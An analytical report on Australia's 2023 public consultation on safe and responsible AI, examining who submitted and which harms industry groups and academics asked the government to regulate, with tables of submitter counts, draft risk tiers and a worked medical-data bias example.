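# Which AI harms industry, academics, civil society and think tanks raised in Australia's 2023 AI consultation

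## The 2023 consultation and who took part

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran a public consultation on the risks of artificial intelligence, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, from 1 June to 4 August 2023. The department issued a discussion paper with 20 questions, held a town hall and a series of roundtables, and received 510 written submissions from technology companies, banks, universities, charities, advocacy groups, industry associations and private citizens. The Australian Government replied on 17 January 2024 in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It summarised the feedback and committed to considering mandatory guardrails, meaning binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings.

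Submitters named many harms, from biased hiring software to catastrophe, but agreed much less about which of them needed legal rules. An organisation can describe a harm at length without wanting a rule against it, or oppose every new AI statute while still expecting regulators to apply existing statutes.

### Why the government asked in 2023

On 1 June, Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released the discussion paper and a National Science and Technology Council report on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. In his launch statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called the safe use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with", cited new antibiotics and fraud prevention as benefits, and said the aim was to build trust and public confidence.

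A Senate committee that examined AI policy in 2024 explained the government's reasoning in Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. Australians were slow to adopt AI, partly because they did not trust it, so the government wanted to know whether existing laws gave people enough protection. On this view, regulation serves adoption as well as safety. One of the consultation's 20 questions was about ways to increase trust "to encourage more people to use AI".

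Australians also had the recent Robodebt scandal in mind. The government had unlawfully used an automated system to find and reclaim supposed welfare overpayments, seriously harming vulnerable people. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme while the consultation was still open. In *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to comment. They don't test this idea, but it is plausible.

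### What the discussion paper covered

The government was looking for gaps in the existing rules and ways to fill them, including regulations, standards, tools, principles and business practices. Its paper also covered automated decision-making (ADM), as the law firm Cornwalls explained to its clients in *Mind the Gap*. ADM is the use of software to make or support decisions about people, whether or not the software learns from data. Robodebt, which compared income records, would count as ADM even if a strict definition of AI excluded it.

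The Australian Government did not seek views on the labour market and skills, national security, intellectual property or purely military uses of AI, although technology with both civilian and military uses was in scope. A submitter's silence on an excluded subject, such as job losses, is therefore little evidence that they were unconcerned about it. Many submitters raised excluded subjects anyway, probably because those subjects mattered to them. In its interim response, the government acknowledged that many had stressed security, and copyright became one of the consultation's biggest disputes.

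Of the 20 questions, one concerned definitions, three concerned gaps and coordination in Australia's current arrangements, and one concerned foreign models worth copying. Six covered particular targets, such as transparency, government's own use of AI and the case for bans. Two covered the effects of bans on trade and the system for checking that products meet standards. The last seven concerned a risk-based approach, in which regulatory duties grow with the risk that an AI system or its use is judged to pose. The final question was whether such an approach should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether it should apply to developers, deployers or both.

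None of the questions invited people to list or rank the harms they feared. The closest was the second question, about which AI risks Australia's existing regulation did not cover. Someone who believed that discrimination law already dealt with biased hiring software had no reason to mention it there, even if they considered it a serious problem. A tally of answers to that question would therefore measure perceived gaps in the law rather than overall concern about harms. Respondents could also skip questions, and Aaronson and Moreno found that some did.

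Submissions were originally due on 26 July, but the government extended the deadline to 4 August. The public could read them online by 22 September, when Copyright Agency, which collects royalties for authors and publishers, published the notice *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023).

### The draft risk tiers

An attachment to the discussion paper set out a draft risk-based approach with three tiers. The table follows the summary in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, which the law firm Mallesons prepared for clients.

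| Tier | Impact | Conditions of use | The government's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training | Computer chess; spam filters; chatbots that direct consumers to service options |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, additional risk management | First-pass credit checks on business borrowers; generative AI that assesses teachers and students; chatbots that direct citizens to essential or emergency services |
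| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with peer review by outside experts, published explanations, additional risk management | Surgical robots; safety-related car components; real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

The tier depends only on how the technology is used. A chatbot that guides a shopper through a menu is low risk, while a similar chatbot that directs someone to an ambulance is medium risk, because a mistake may be difficult to reverse. The same few types of duties apply in every tier. Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) lists impact assessment, human oversight, training, explanation, and documentation with monitoring. The tiers differ in how demanding these duties are and who checks them. Someone outside the organisation reviews its assessment only in the top tier.

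Nearly all of this consists of ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, such as a duty to test. Ex post rules apply afterwards, such as when a court orders compensation or a regulator imposes a fine. Australia already had many ex post rules that could apply to AI, and much of the later debate was about whether they were enough.

The tiers depend on how severe a harm would be and how long it would last. Mallesons' summary of them doesn't mention likelihood. Catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, is hard to place in this scheme. So is its most extreme form, existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent ruin. By the wording, such harms belong in the top tier because no harm is harder to reverse. But the examples include surgical robots and self-driving cars, and an accident with either usually injures only a few people.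 The examples don't include frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users and people cannot correct or stop it. In its second-last question, the government asked submitters how the scheme might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models.

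### When a harm counts as regulable

In this report, a harm is *regulable* for a given submitter if that submitter asks the state to prevent or remedy it through binding rules, whether new or already in force. This definition separates requests for law from expressions of concern, so that we can compare what the different groups wanted.

The Parliament of Australia records that the government's discussion paper gave recruitment algorithms that put male candidates ahead of female ones as an example of harm. Four hypothetical submitters could all name this harm while making different proposals, or none. An advocacy group might want a new law requiring employers to test such software before using it. An employers' association might oppose any new law but want the authorities to enforce existing discrimination law against employers whose software is biased. A software company might propose a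 voluntary code of practice, and a private citizen might describe the problem without proposing a solution.

All four submitters were concerned about biased hiring, but only the advocacy group and the employers' association treat it as something that can be regulated; the software company and the citizen do not. Two submitters wanted binding rules, and one wanted a new law. Many loose claims about what "industry" or "the public" asked for in 2023 come from confusing these counts.

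The employers' association is the easiest of the four to misread, because in a two-page submission a single sentence can separate a request to enforce discrimination law from a remark that the law exists. Discrimination law is technology-neutral, so it applies to an employer who unlawfully rejects women whether or not the employer used an algorithm. A request to enforce it is a request for a binding rule. A company that only notes that the law exists, and wants the government to do nothing, is leaving the harm to existing law.

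Endorsing the risk tiers did not necessarily mean wanting strict rules on biased hiring. According to the National Law Review, the discussion paper treated AI in hiring as a use with lasting effects on people and contemplated frequent internal monitoring and staff training for it. That sounds like the medium tier, whereas the European Union had put recruitment on its list of high-risk uses. Someone who endorsed the Australian tiers as they stood might have endorsed fairly light rules for biased hiring, and someone who endorsed them as a voluntary tool would have endorsed no binding rules.

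### Who sent submissions

The Australian Government received 510 submissions. It states on its consultation page that it published 448 of them, but the list there contains 447. The other 62 or 63 were private, so outsiders cannot know who wrote them or what they asked for.

Aaronson and Moreno worked from the 447 responses. They listed every respondent and grouped them by how they described themselves or their organisations. Their counts are below, with each group's share calculated from them.

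| Group | Submissions | Share of 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 36.0% |
| Firms | 106 | 23.7% |
| Research bodies, universities and think tanks | 66 | 14.8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 65 | 14.5% |
| Business and trade associations | 30 | 6.7% |
| Other | 14 | 3.1% |
| Government bodies | 5 | 1.1% |

Aaronson and Moreno give different percentages in their table and their text: 6.7% and 14.30% for trade associations, 1.3% and 2.69% for government bodies, and 14.3% and 14.13% for non-profits. The shares in the text total more than 105% even without the "other" group, so they cannot all be right. The table is more reliable, but its percentages for non-profits and government bodies fit counts of 64 and 6 better than the listed 65 and 5, possibly because one submitter was moved between groups during drafting. The number of anonymous individuals is 47 in the table and 81 in the text.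 Aaronson and Moreno also report 81 for the American consultation, so the text probably repeats that figure by mistake.

Firms and trade associations together sent 136 of the published submissions, and research bodies and non-profits together sent 131, so organised business and its most likely critics sent about the same number. The two groups' submissions may not have carried equal weight, because a trade association may write on behalf of hundreds of members, yet its submission counts the same as one from a start-up.

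The figures also combine think tanks with universities, so they don't show how many think tanks took part. They count consumer and rights groups among the charities. Some bodies fit more than one category, such as CSIRO, the national science agency, which is both a research body and part of government. Regulators also made submissions, including DP-REG, a forum where independent regulators of digital platforms share information.

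Australia's consultation drew more heavily on organisations than those of the other two countries in the study. Individuals sent 74% of the 326 comments in the US consultation on AI models whose inner workings anyone can download. Colombia gave people little more than a week to comment and received 73 responses, more than half from academia. Australia also did more to meet people directly, holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants, three ministerial roundtables with 64, four other in-person roundtables with 59 and four online roundtables with 81. These events had 549 attendances in total, but the government released no details of who attended, and Aaronson and Moreno could not find out. Nobody outside government can therefore tell which interest groups contributed to the official summary of public opinion through these events.

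Aaronson and Moreno were mainly interested in whether governments listen. They placed each country on a scale adapted from one that public participation practitioners use, which runs from informing people, through consulting them, to letting them decide. Australia got as far as informing, consulting and acknowledging. They credit it with explaining how the comments led to a temporary expert group on AI, but don't call it responsive because, in their view, none of the three governments changed policy in response to the comments. Some of their own evidence supports a milder judgement. They classified the people who commented, but not the harms those people raised.

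### How many wrote as individuals

Published accounts disagree most on the share of private citizens. The government gave it as about 20% in its interim response and "over 20%" on the web page announcing that response. Bartlett gave over 25% in *AI regulation in Australia*, an article for the consultancy Deloitte, and Aaronson and Moreno gave 36%.

Part of the gap could arise because the two counts used different totals. Aaronson and Moreno could see only the published submissions, while the government had all 510. But even if every private submission came from an organisation, the 161 individuals Aaronson and Moreno counted would still make up 32% of the 510. A 20% share is only 102 submitters, so the government must have classified about 59 of those individuals as something else, and more if any individuals made private submissions.

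The shares of individuals and businesses also suggest that the government and Aaronson and Moreno used different categories. The government described individuals, at about 20%, as the largest group, but firms and trade associations make up at least 27% of all 510 submissions in Aaronson and Moreno's count. Individuals could be the largest group only if the government split business into smaller categories, and it does list law firms and health organisations separately from industry and its peak bodies.

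Deloitte and the government may have left out anonymous submitters, which could explain the missing 59. Removing the 47 anonymous submitters from Aaronson and Moreno's 161 leaves 114 named individuals, who make up 25.5% of the published submissions and 22.4% of all those received. Those shares would fit Deloitte's "over 25%" and the government's "over 20%" respectively. Neither Deloitte nor the government explains its method, so the match may be a coincidence.

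Some of the 161 individuals may also be academics who wrote in their own names. The government's interim response identifies one submitter only as "Professor Rocky Scopelliti", who could reasonably be counted with either academia or the public. Classifying these academics would affect a comparison of interest groups more than the treatment of anonymous citizens would. If 30 of the individuals were academics, moving them to the research group would enlarge it by nearly half.

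### What earlier readings of the submissions did

The government has read more of the submissions than anyone else, and its summary is the natural place to look for a count of harms. It contains none. In the interim response the Australian Government sorted the risks that people raised into five kinds:

- technical risks, such as inaccurate design or biased training data, which may produce unfair results for some groups
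- unpredictability and opacity, which make it hard to find the source of an error or hold anyone accountable
- domain-specific risks, which arise where AI meets an existing problem, as with deepfake pornography or disinformation
- systemic risks, from highly capable frontier models and from generative AI that anyone can use
- unforeseen risks, which nobody can yet name because the technology changes so fast

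These five kinds overlap. A complaint about biased hiring software could fall under technical risks, if the bias comes from training data, or under opacity, which the government illustrates with a "black box" that assesses job applications. The kinds also don't show what a submitter wanted done. Elsewhere, the interim response reports that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumers and academics were more likely to call for new ones. It gives no numbers for this, and relies throughout on words such as "many", "some" and "almost all". These words have some authority because the people who chose them had the whole record, but a reader cannot check them or tell whether "many" means 40 submitters or 200.

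Two professional firms published their own reviews of the submissions. The law firm HSF Kramer read a sample and attributed opinions to 13 named submitters. Eight are companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, National Australia Bank and HSF Kramer itself, and five are research bodies. The firm names no consumer or rights groups and does not explain how it chose the sample. Its finding of general support for a risk-based approach may well be correct, since the government reports the same, but the sample was unlikely to show what consumer advocates thought.

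Bartlett's article for Deloitte draws on "a selection of submissions", arranged by economic sector. She reports a consistent theme that regulation should be "pro-innovation", and says that OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured sector-by-sector rules. She also notes that more than a quarter of the submissions came from individuals, but does not report what they said. InnovationAus' *Way forward on AI regulation divides Australia* appeared even earlier, as the consultation closed, and drew on the handful of submissions then public. It found little consensus, with many submitters favouring existing technology-neutral law and bans only as a last resort. Both articles are useful reports of what particular organisations wrote, but weak evidence of how common a view was.

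No peer-reviewed study appears to have coded the 2023 submissions by harm and by group, but researchers have done comparable work elsewhere. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) examines the public consultation on the EU's AI Act and measures separately how concerned each group was about AI and how strict it wanted regulation to be. Business differed from the other groups on both measures. Technology companies were less concerned about AI than other companies were but wanted regulation of about the same strictness, so a company's level of concern was a poor guide to what it would accept in law. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) is a more limited Australian precedent. It analyses submissions to an earlier consultation, mostly from Australian bodies, and covers only how people can challenge a decision that an algorithm has made about them.

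## What industry asked the government to regulate

The main business groups accepted that AI could do harm but opposed a general AI statute. They argued that harm comes from what people do with AI, and that Australian law already governs most of those uses. They said a statute for all AI would repeat existing duties, confuse companies and drive investment overseas. The Business Council of Australia, a lobby group for large companies, makes the fullest version of this case in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a filing with a state inquiry. The council's submission to the federal consultation is attached to it.

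### The case against an AI Act

The Tech Council of Australia, the technology sector's peak body, compared AI with manufacturing in its submission to the same state inquiry, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). Australia has no Manufacturing Act. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical products, food authorities enforce food standards, and the competition and consumer regulator handles product safety, because different products can harm people in different ways. By the same reasoning, AI in a company's back office needs different rules from AI in policing or surgery.

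In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), the Communications Alliance, the telecommunications industry's main trade body, also asked that any new rules depend on the purpose of an AI system, not on the activity it performs. The technology that generates deepfakes or child abuse material can find and remove them too, so a rule against the activity could restrict both uses. The Alliance also opposed banning the use of AI for things that are legal to do by other means. It cited the European Union's proposed ban on AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Gambling advertisements are legal and arguably do the same without AI.

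That example could equally persuade a reader that gambling advertisements need stricter rules. The principle is also weaker where AI changes how much of something people can do. The Tech Council's list of harms includes misinformation at scale, where the quantity is much of the problem.

The Business Council of Australia sorted complaints about generative AI into three groups and argued that existing law already covers each. For flawed training data, such as biased or improperly obtained material, it cited the Privacy Act and anti-discrimination law. For users who set out to produce illegal or abusive material, it cited the criminal code and laws on online safety, workplace safety and abhorrent violent material. For harmful outputs, such as leaked personal information or false statements, it cited privacy, data security and consumer law.

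The council listed these laws without working through an example, which would have helped show their limits. As the council noted, anti-discrimination law covers biased data only if the bias concerns a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Software that marks people down for their postcode may not be covered. The council also thought the law should leave some problems alone. For instance, if an employee accidentally pastes confidential information into a chatbot, it thought the employee and the employer should manage that themselves.

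The council argued that a single AI Act would capture far more than the government intended, citing the draft risk tiers. Under the lowest tier, people who play chess against a computer would need training or an explanation, for no obvious benefit. The top tier included automated vehicles, although mines and farms had run them safely on private land for years, often to keep workers out of danger. These are fair criticisms of the government's examples, but they are weaker as criticisms of a statute limited to high-risk uses. The council also supported a risk-based approach once the government had substantially revised it.

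Its most substantial example of conflicting duties concerned bias. A lender that wants to check whether its software treats disabled applicants worse than others has to know which applicants are disabled. But the Privacy Act restricts the use of such sensitive information, and the government was also urging companies to hold less data in case of a breach. A duty to test for bias would therefore conflict with privacy and security policy. The conflict is real, but it would exist without a new AI law, because a lender checking its compliance with existing discrimination law would face the same obstacle.

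### Guidance before law

The Business Council of Australia wanted regulators to start by issuing guidance on how existing law applies to AI. It proposed temporary teams of regulators, businesses and academics, each with a deadline, and suggested the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) as the pilot. The discussion paper had presented the TGA's guidance on medical software as relevant to AI, but the Business Council said the TGA had explicitly excluded AI from it. The Tech Council of Australia cited the agency's medical software guidance as evidence that regulators were already clarifying their rules for AI. If the Business Council was right, this guidance, one of the Tech Council's main examples of existing regulation at work, left a gap for AI.

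If the government did go further, the Business Council thought it should start by encouraging organisations to disclose how they govern their own use of AI, similar to modern slavery reporting. It doubted that telling customers about each automated decision would help them, because people would learn to click past the notices as they do with cookie banners. It was also wary of a quick response to Robodebt, and warned that a broad definition of automated decision-making in privacy law could cover any service that runs on a computer.

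Guidance is not binding, and the Business Council mostly pointed to existing law without asking the authorities to enforce it more actively. But the Communications Alliance asked for regulators to have the capacity and resources to enforce existing law against AI, and the Tech Council asked the state government to support regulators in enforcing it. Both therefore treated harms such as discrimination and privacy breaches as ones that can be regulated, though they opposed an AI Act as firmly as the Business Council did.

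### AI developers and cloud providers

Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Meta all made submissions. The available summaries, by a law firm, a consultancy and a news site, describe the companies' recommendations in more detail than the harms they had in mind.

*Google suggests regulations*, an unsigned news article from Government Career, summarises Google's main concern as who is liable when somebody misuses an AI system. Google wanted the law to settle this and argued that an organisation should not be responsible for other people's misuse of its technology. It proposed that the government advise on how to assess risks and that the organisation deploying a system be responsible for validating it. Google accepted that transparency matters but warned that a duty to explain every output fully could make AI less useful. It also asked for privacy laws that let data cross borders,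 protection from competition law when companies research AI safety together, and looser copyright rules.

The law firm HSF Kramer adds that Google wanted rules to weigh the likelihood of harm as well as its severity, which would have filled the gap in the draft tiers, and that Google supported notices and a human in the loop for high-risk practices. The firm also reports that Microsoft wanted a narrower definition of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, and stressed that developers do not deploy these models directly to users.

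AWS also supported a risk-based approach. In a blog post for government customers, AWS reports that its submission asked the government to recognise ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Amazon was seeking certification under the standard when the post was published, so it would have benefited from official recognition. Recognition could still be a good idea, but a start-up may struggle to meet a standard that a cloud company can meet easily.

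Meta, Google and OpenAI preferred sector-by-sector rules. According to Bartlett, this was because they thought AI systems differ so much between sectors that only people with deep knowledge of a sector can regulate them well. But OpenAI also proposed registering and licensing future foundation models.

Under sector-by-sector regulation, a banking regulator supervises the bank that uses a model but may have no authority over the company that trained it. Together with Google's position on misuse, this would put most of the duties on developers' customers. There is a good argument for that, because the customer decides what the software does and to whom, but a bank cannot correct a fault in a model whose training data it has never seen.

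BSA is an international software trade association whose members in May 2024 included AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian. In its 2023 submission, which it later summarised in a letter to a Senate committee (BSA, 2024), it asked the government to define developers and deployers separately and give each group duties to match its role. It also asked the government to concentrate on high-risk uses and use impact assessments for them. In an impact assessment, an organisation records the main choices it made in designing or deploying a system, and its reasons, so that it can find and reduce the risks.

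The policy paper attached to the letter is addressed to governments worldwide. In it, BSA, a trade association representing some of the largest software companies, supports making these assessments compulsory for anyone who develops or deploys high-risk AI, and requiring organisations to affirm publicly that they have done them. This duty would apply before any harm occurred. BSA suggests that AI may be high-risk when it makes decisions that determine whether someone gets housing, a job, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to public places, which would clearly include biased hiring software.

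### Australian technology firms and their trade bodies

Atlassian, the Australian workplace software company, wanted what HSF Kramer describes as a mix of "hard" and "soft" law, meaning binding rules together with guidance, standards and voluntary codes. According to the firm's summary, Atlassian also proposed a "traffic-light" ranking to help governments decide which harms to deal with first. Priority would go to harms that were already happening or imminent and that existing law did not cover. HSF Kramer does not report which harms Atlassian would have marked red. The proposal assumes that existing law did not cover some present harms, which the Business Council was reluctant to accept.

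Canva, the design software company, asked for definitions that match those used overseas and that separate generative AI from other kinds. According to HSF Kramer, its reason was that generative systems are less predictable and so carry different risks. This is somewhat at odds with the trade bodies' position that the law should regulate only how AI is used, not the technology itself. If one kind of AI is riskier because of how it works, a regulator has some reason to treat it differently whatever its user intends.

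The Tech Council of Australia was more open to new rules in June 2023 than it was later, when it opposed an AI Act. On the day the discussion paper came out, its chief executive, Kate Pounder, called it a "common misconception" that AI was unregulated in Australia, but said it was time to discuss whether the country needed stronger governance.

By October, the Tech Council of Australia had identified several weaknesses in the existing arrangements. It said regulators had not explained how they would apply the law to AI, and nobody had settled how to divide responsibility among those who supply data and those who build, deploy and use a system. It also said that privacy law was out of date by international standards and that no body coordinated AI policy nationally. It took its categories of harm from the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney.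 They included biased or insecure systems, deliberate misuse such as AI-powered cyberattacks, and reckless overuse, such as inappropriate facial recognition and carbon emissions from excessive computing.

The Tech Council wanted targeted reform where there were genuine gaps, and an expert body to advise regulators. It opposed a new AI regulator, arguing that it would draw specialists away from the agencies that needed them. The Communications Alliance similarly proposed a central "AI capacity unit" to advise regulators, help organisations manage risk and run sandboxes, which are controlled environments where companies can test new products. It wanted the unit to be as independent of the executive as possible, partly so that businesses would speak to it more freely.

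The Alliance was among the most cautious about legislation. It preferred voluntary or "light-touch" measures, as in Britain and Singapore, and saw merit in Australia not taking a leading role. Its worries included greater inequality, security risks and disinformation, but it thought a badly designed early rule could do more damage than waiting. It pointed out that the EU had already amended its draft AI Act to cover large language models.

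Nearly every business group asked the government to look for gaps in existing law before legislating, but few described what a gap would look like. The Alliance, which did, proposed asking whether the law assigns responsibility properly between developers and deployers, whether it prevents or limits unlawful uses of AI, and whether people affected by an AI decision get enough transparency, explanation and opportunity to challenge it. The Tech Council's account of unsettled responsibilities suggests that Australian law already fell short on the first of these questions.

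In the published summary of its *Response to the 'Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia'*, the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry asks only for harmony with international frameworks where possible, so that the sector can keep growing. The summary does not mention any harm to the public. The request largely leaves open how strict the rules should be, since the European Union and Britain were moving in different directions at the time.

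Some companies made their own submissions and were also represented by trade bodies, so counting each submission as a separate opinion counts those companies more than once. BSA listed AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian as members in 2024, and all four also made their own submissions. The Communications Alliance, whose members include platform companies, made nearly the same requests as Google on privacy, copyright, liability and cooperation in safety research.

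### Banks and insurers

National Australia Bank, one of the country's largest banks, preferred existing laws to new AI rules, perhaps because it already answered to financial regulators. According to HSF Kramer's summary, the bank wanted to harmonise existing legislation and thought privacy law and financial services regulation could deal with emerging risks in its sector. Because reform takes time, it also wanted people to know how current laws apply. It would accept a new AI rule only where existing law failed to cover a material risk, and only as far as necessary to close that gap. The bank would therefore have required proof of a gap before any new rule, while Atlassian's ranking began with harms the law had missed.

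Insurtech Australia, the trade body for insurance technology companies, admits in its *Discussion Paper* that existing laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection can help people only after they have been harmed. No law specifically governed how companies develop and use AI, with the arguable exception of consumer guarantees. Insurtech Australia prepared the paper after a roundtable with its members and with help from the law firm DLA Piper.

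Insurtech Australia considered several ways to fill the gap but did not support most of them. It did not endorse legislation on how companies develop AI because it thought such laws would stifle innovation. Poor training data could produce biased or false results, and no law required anyone to check the data, but Insurtech Australia doubted that compulsory checks were practical for such large datasets. For attacks in which outsiders corrupt training data or alter an algorithm, it asked for official guidance and for tax concessions for companies that invest in security, so the public would have paid for part of the protection.

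It accepted binding rules more readily in three areas. Businesses could be required to give customers an overview of how they use AI, much as they already explain how they handle personal information. Privacy law could limit scraping personal information from the internet to train AI, or require developers to train on synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. It also said the government should regulate deepfakes that copy someone's likeness without consent, provided the rule did not restrict the underlying technology.

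Its position on bans is less clear. At first it supported banning or restricting uses with an inherently high risk of harm, and spoke well of the European limits on real-time emotional monitoring and on social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. Two questions later it opposed complete bans because insurers might one day want to use social scoring to help decide whether to cover someone, and facial recognition to read a customer's mood during a service call. It called the second use more innocuous. The submission may combine the views of members who disagreed, but the contradiction also shows how support for a ban can weaken once a business sees a use for what would be banned.

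### Lost innovation as a harm

Industry submissions also warned that Australia would lose products, investment and productivity if it made the wrong rules or made them too early. They repeatedly cited $115 billion, the upper end of a forecast in a study by the Tech Council and Microsoft that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. About 70% of the gain would come from automating repetitive parts of people's jobs, 20% from better work and 10% from new products and services. The Business Council of Australia, which credited the study to Microsoft alone, twice quoted only the upper figure before giving the full range.

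This forecast of what the technology might be worth comes from a trade body and a company that sells it. It does not estimate the cost of regulation, which would require comparing adoption with and without a given rule. If the gains rose in line with adoption, a rule that cut adoption by a tenth would cost between $4.5 billion and $11.5 billion a year, and a rule that raised adoption by a tenth by increasing trust in AI would add the same amount. The forecast contains no evidence about which result is more likely.

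The Business Council claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law, had reduced innovation, competition and jobs, especially among smaller firms, with only marginal or short-lived benefits to citizens. It cited a 2022 review by Garrett Johnson of economic research on the law. This is the best evidence about regulation in the submissions, because it concerns a law that was already in force. Still, a privacy law that applies to almost every business is an imperfect guide to the effects of rules for high-risk AI. The council itself called privacy law one of the pillars of responsible AI regulation.

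The council's only evidence on the European AI Act was a December 2022 survey about the Act's expected impact. The Act was not yet final, so nobody could have measured its effects. The council also said that major businesses had decided against launching products in Europe because of regulatory uncertainty, but it named none of them.

Industry groups also cited figures on Australia's weak economy without connecting the weakness to AI rules. The Business Council noted that business investment was near a 30-year low as a share of GDP, and the Tech Council of Australia noted that the country attracted just 0.3% of the world's venture capital. Australia had no AI Act at the time, so something else must have caused both. The Communications Alliance warned that Australia would fall behind its peers, and Insurtech Australia referred at least ten times to rules that might stifle innovation, but neither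 estimated the size of the loss.

Insurtech Australia argued that start-ups, where much of the industry's innovation begins, may lack the compliance staff that large insurers have. It suggested lighter requirements for how smaller organisations show that their systems meet standards, but acknowledged that a small company can also use AI in dangerous ways.

Industry and government partly agreed on why AI adoption was slow. Insurtech Australia accepted that distrust was holding AI back, though it blamed this mainly on a lack of public knowledge and recommended education. The Business Council conceded that well-designed laws can create certainty and trust, and Pounder had said in June that the debate over stronger governance mattered as much for investment certainty as for protecting consumers. If uncertainty deters investors, a clear statute might reassure them as well as guidance would. Industry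 preferred guidance because regulators can issue and revise it faster. That is a reasonable argument about timing, but industry did not estimate how much a well-drafted law would reduce innovation.

The table pairs some harms industry raised with the remedies it preferred. The entries for Google, Atlassian and National Australia Bank rely on the news and law-firm summaries.

| Harm | Preferred instrument | Submission |
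|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | Existing privacy and anti-discrimination law, with new guidance | Business Council of Australia |
| Harmful decisions about jobs, credit or housing | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | BSA |
| Deepfakes made without consent | Rules on the use, leaving the technology alone | Insurtech Australia |
| Misuse of someone else's AI system | Clear liability rules that spare the developer | Google, in Government Career |
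| Present harms that existing law misses | Binding and voluntary measures, with the harms ranked by urgency | Atlassian, in HSF Kramer |
| Material risks with a proven legal gap | A targeted rule that closes only that gap | National Australia Bank, in HSF Kramer |
| Lost innovation | Voluntary or light-touch measures | Communications Alliance |

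## What academics and research bodies asked the government to regulate

Business groups mostly wanted the law to govern how people use finished AI systems. Academics told the government that many harms begin earlier, when a company collects data or trains a model, so rules that cover only the final use come too late to prevent them. They also doubted that the people harmed could get a remedy afterwards. They agreed much less about the solution. Of four groups of law and technology researchers, two asked for an AI Act, one argued against it and one took no side.

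### Harms at each stage

The Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is a publicly funded network of more than 80 researchers at nine universities. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023) included a diagram of the harms that can arise over the life of an AI system. The lead author, Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney, had used the diagram in a talk six days after the consultation opened. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, reported for the centre that the government then adapted it for the interim response. The table sets out the government's four stages and adds harms from the text of the ADM+S submission.

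| Stage | What happens | Harms named by the Australian Government | Further harms named by Weatherall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers gather, clean and process data | Use of intellectual property without permission; biases and errors that carry through to the output | Scraping of personal information with little privacy protection; labour problems among the workers who label data |
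| Training | Developers feed the data to a model and refine it | Environmental damage; designs that do not guard against harmful uses later | Water use and mining; bias concentrated in one model that many products share |
| Release | Users get the model through an app or an existing service | Weak competition, with unreasonable prices, unfair contracts and unequal access | A few companies controlling access to knowledge; researchers locked out |
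| Output | The model produces text, predictions or decisions | Discrimination, deception and malice; damage to social cohesion, jobs and human rights | Manipulation of users' emotions; users revealing more to a chatbot than they would to a less human-seeming system |

A rule about how an AI system is finally used can miss these harms. Some occur before anyone uses the system, when workers label data or a data centre draws water. Others start as a fault in the data or the model, which a customer may be unable to see or fix.

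Environmental harm is the clearest example of damage done before an AI system is used, and the main business groups hardly mentioned it. Weatherall and colleagues said Australian law did little to make developers consider it. They suggested following the European Parliament's draft AI Act, which would have required developers of high-risk systems to build in a way to record energy use. They also wanted the government to review its rules on data centres, undersea cables and electronic waste. They cited a survey of 95 machine learning models, 61 of which relied mainly on high-carbon energy such as coal and gas. The other 34 are more than a third of the total, though Weatherall and colleagues described them as less than a quarter.

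### A medical model trained on the wrong patients

The Australian Government gave the example of a healthcare model trained on unrepresentative data, which might contribute to worse health outcomes for the groups missing from the data. It did not follow the example through the four stages. Suppose a company builds software that reads patient records to find people who need urgent kidney tests.

The company collects its records mainly from city hospitals, so only 5% come from remote communities. Such a gap is realistic. Weatherall and colleagues report that 23.6% of Australians are digitally excluded, meaning they lack the access, money or skills to use online services properly. In very remote areas, First Nations people score 23.5 points lower than other Australians on a 100-point index of digital inclusion. As a result, training data under-represent excluded people.

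During training, the company finds that the software is right for 93% of patients. It is right for 94% of city patients and 70% of remote patients, but the remote patients are so few that they barely affect the average. A company that checks only the average will not notice the problem.

The company then sells the software to a clinic in a remote town. The clinic reads the 93% figure in the brochure, has few other products to choose from and cannot inspect the training data. The software gives the wrong output for about 30 of every 100 patients there, when the brochure had led the clinic to expect seven, and some patients miss tests they need.

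A rule could require the clinic to tell patients about the software or stop using it, but only the company can retrain the model. A duty to check data quality could have exposed the gap at the start, and a duty to report accuracy separately for each patient group could have exposed it during training. The government's draft tiers required neither. Weatherall and colleagues criticised the omission of data quality, which the European draft made a basic requirement for high-risk systems. Australia's Privacy Act has some rules on data quality, but they cover only personal information.

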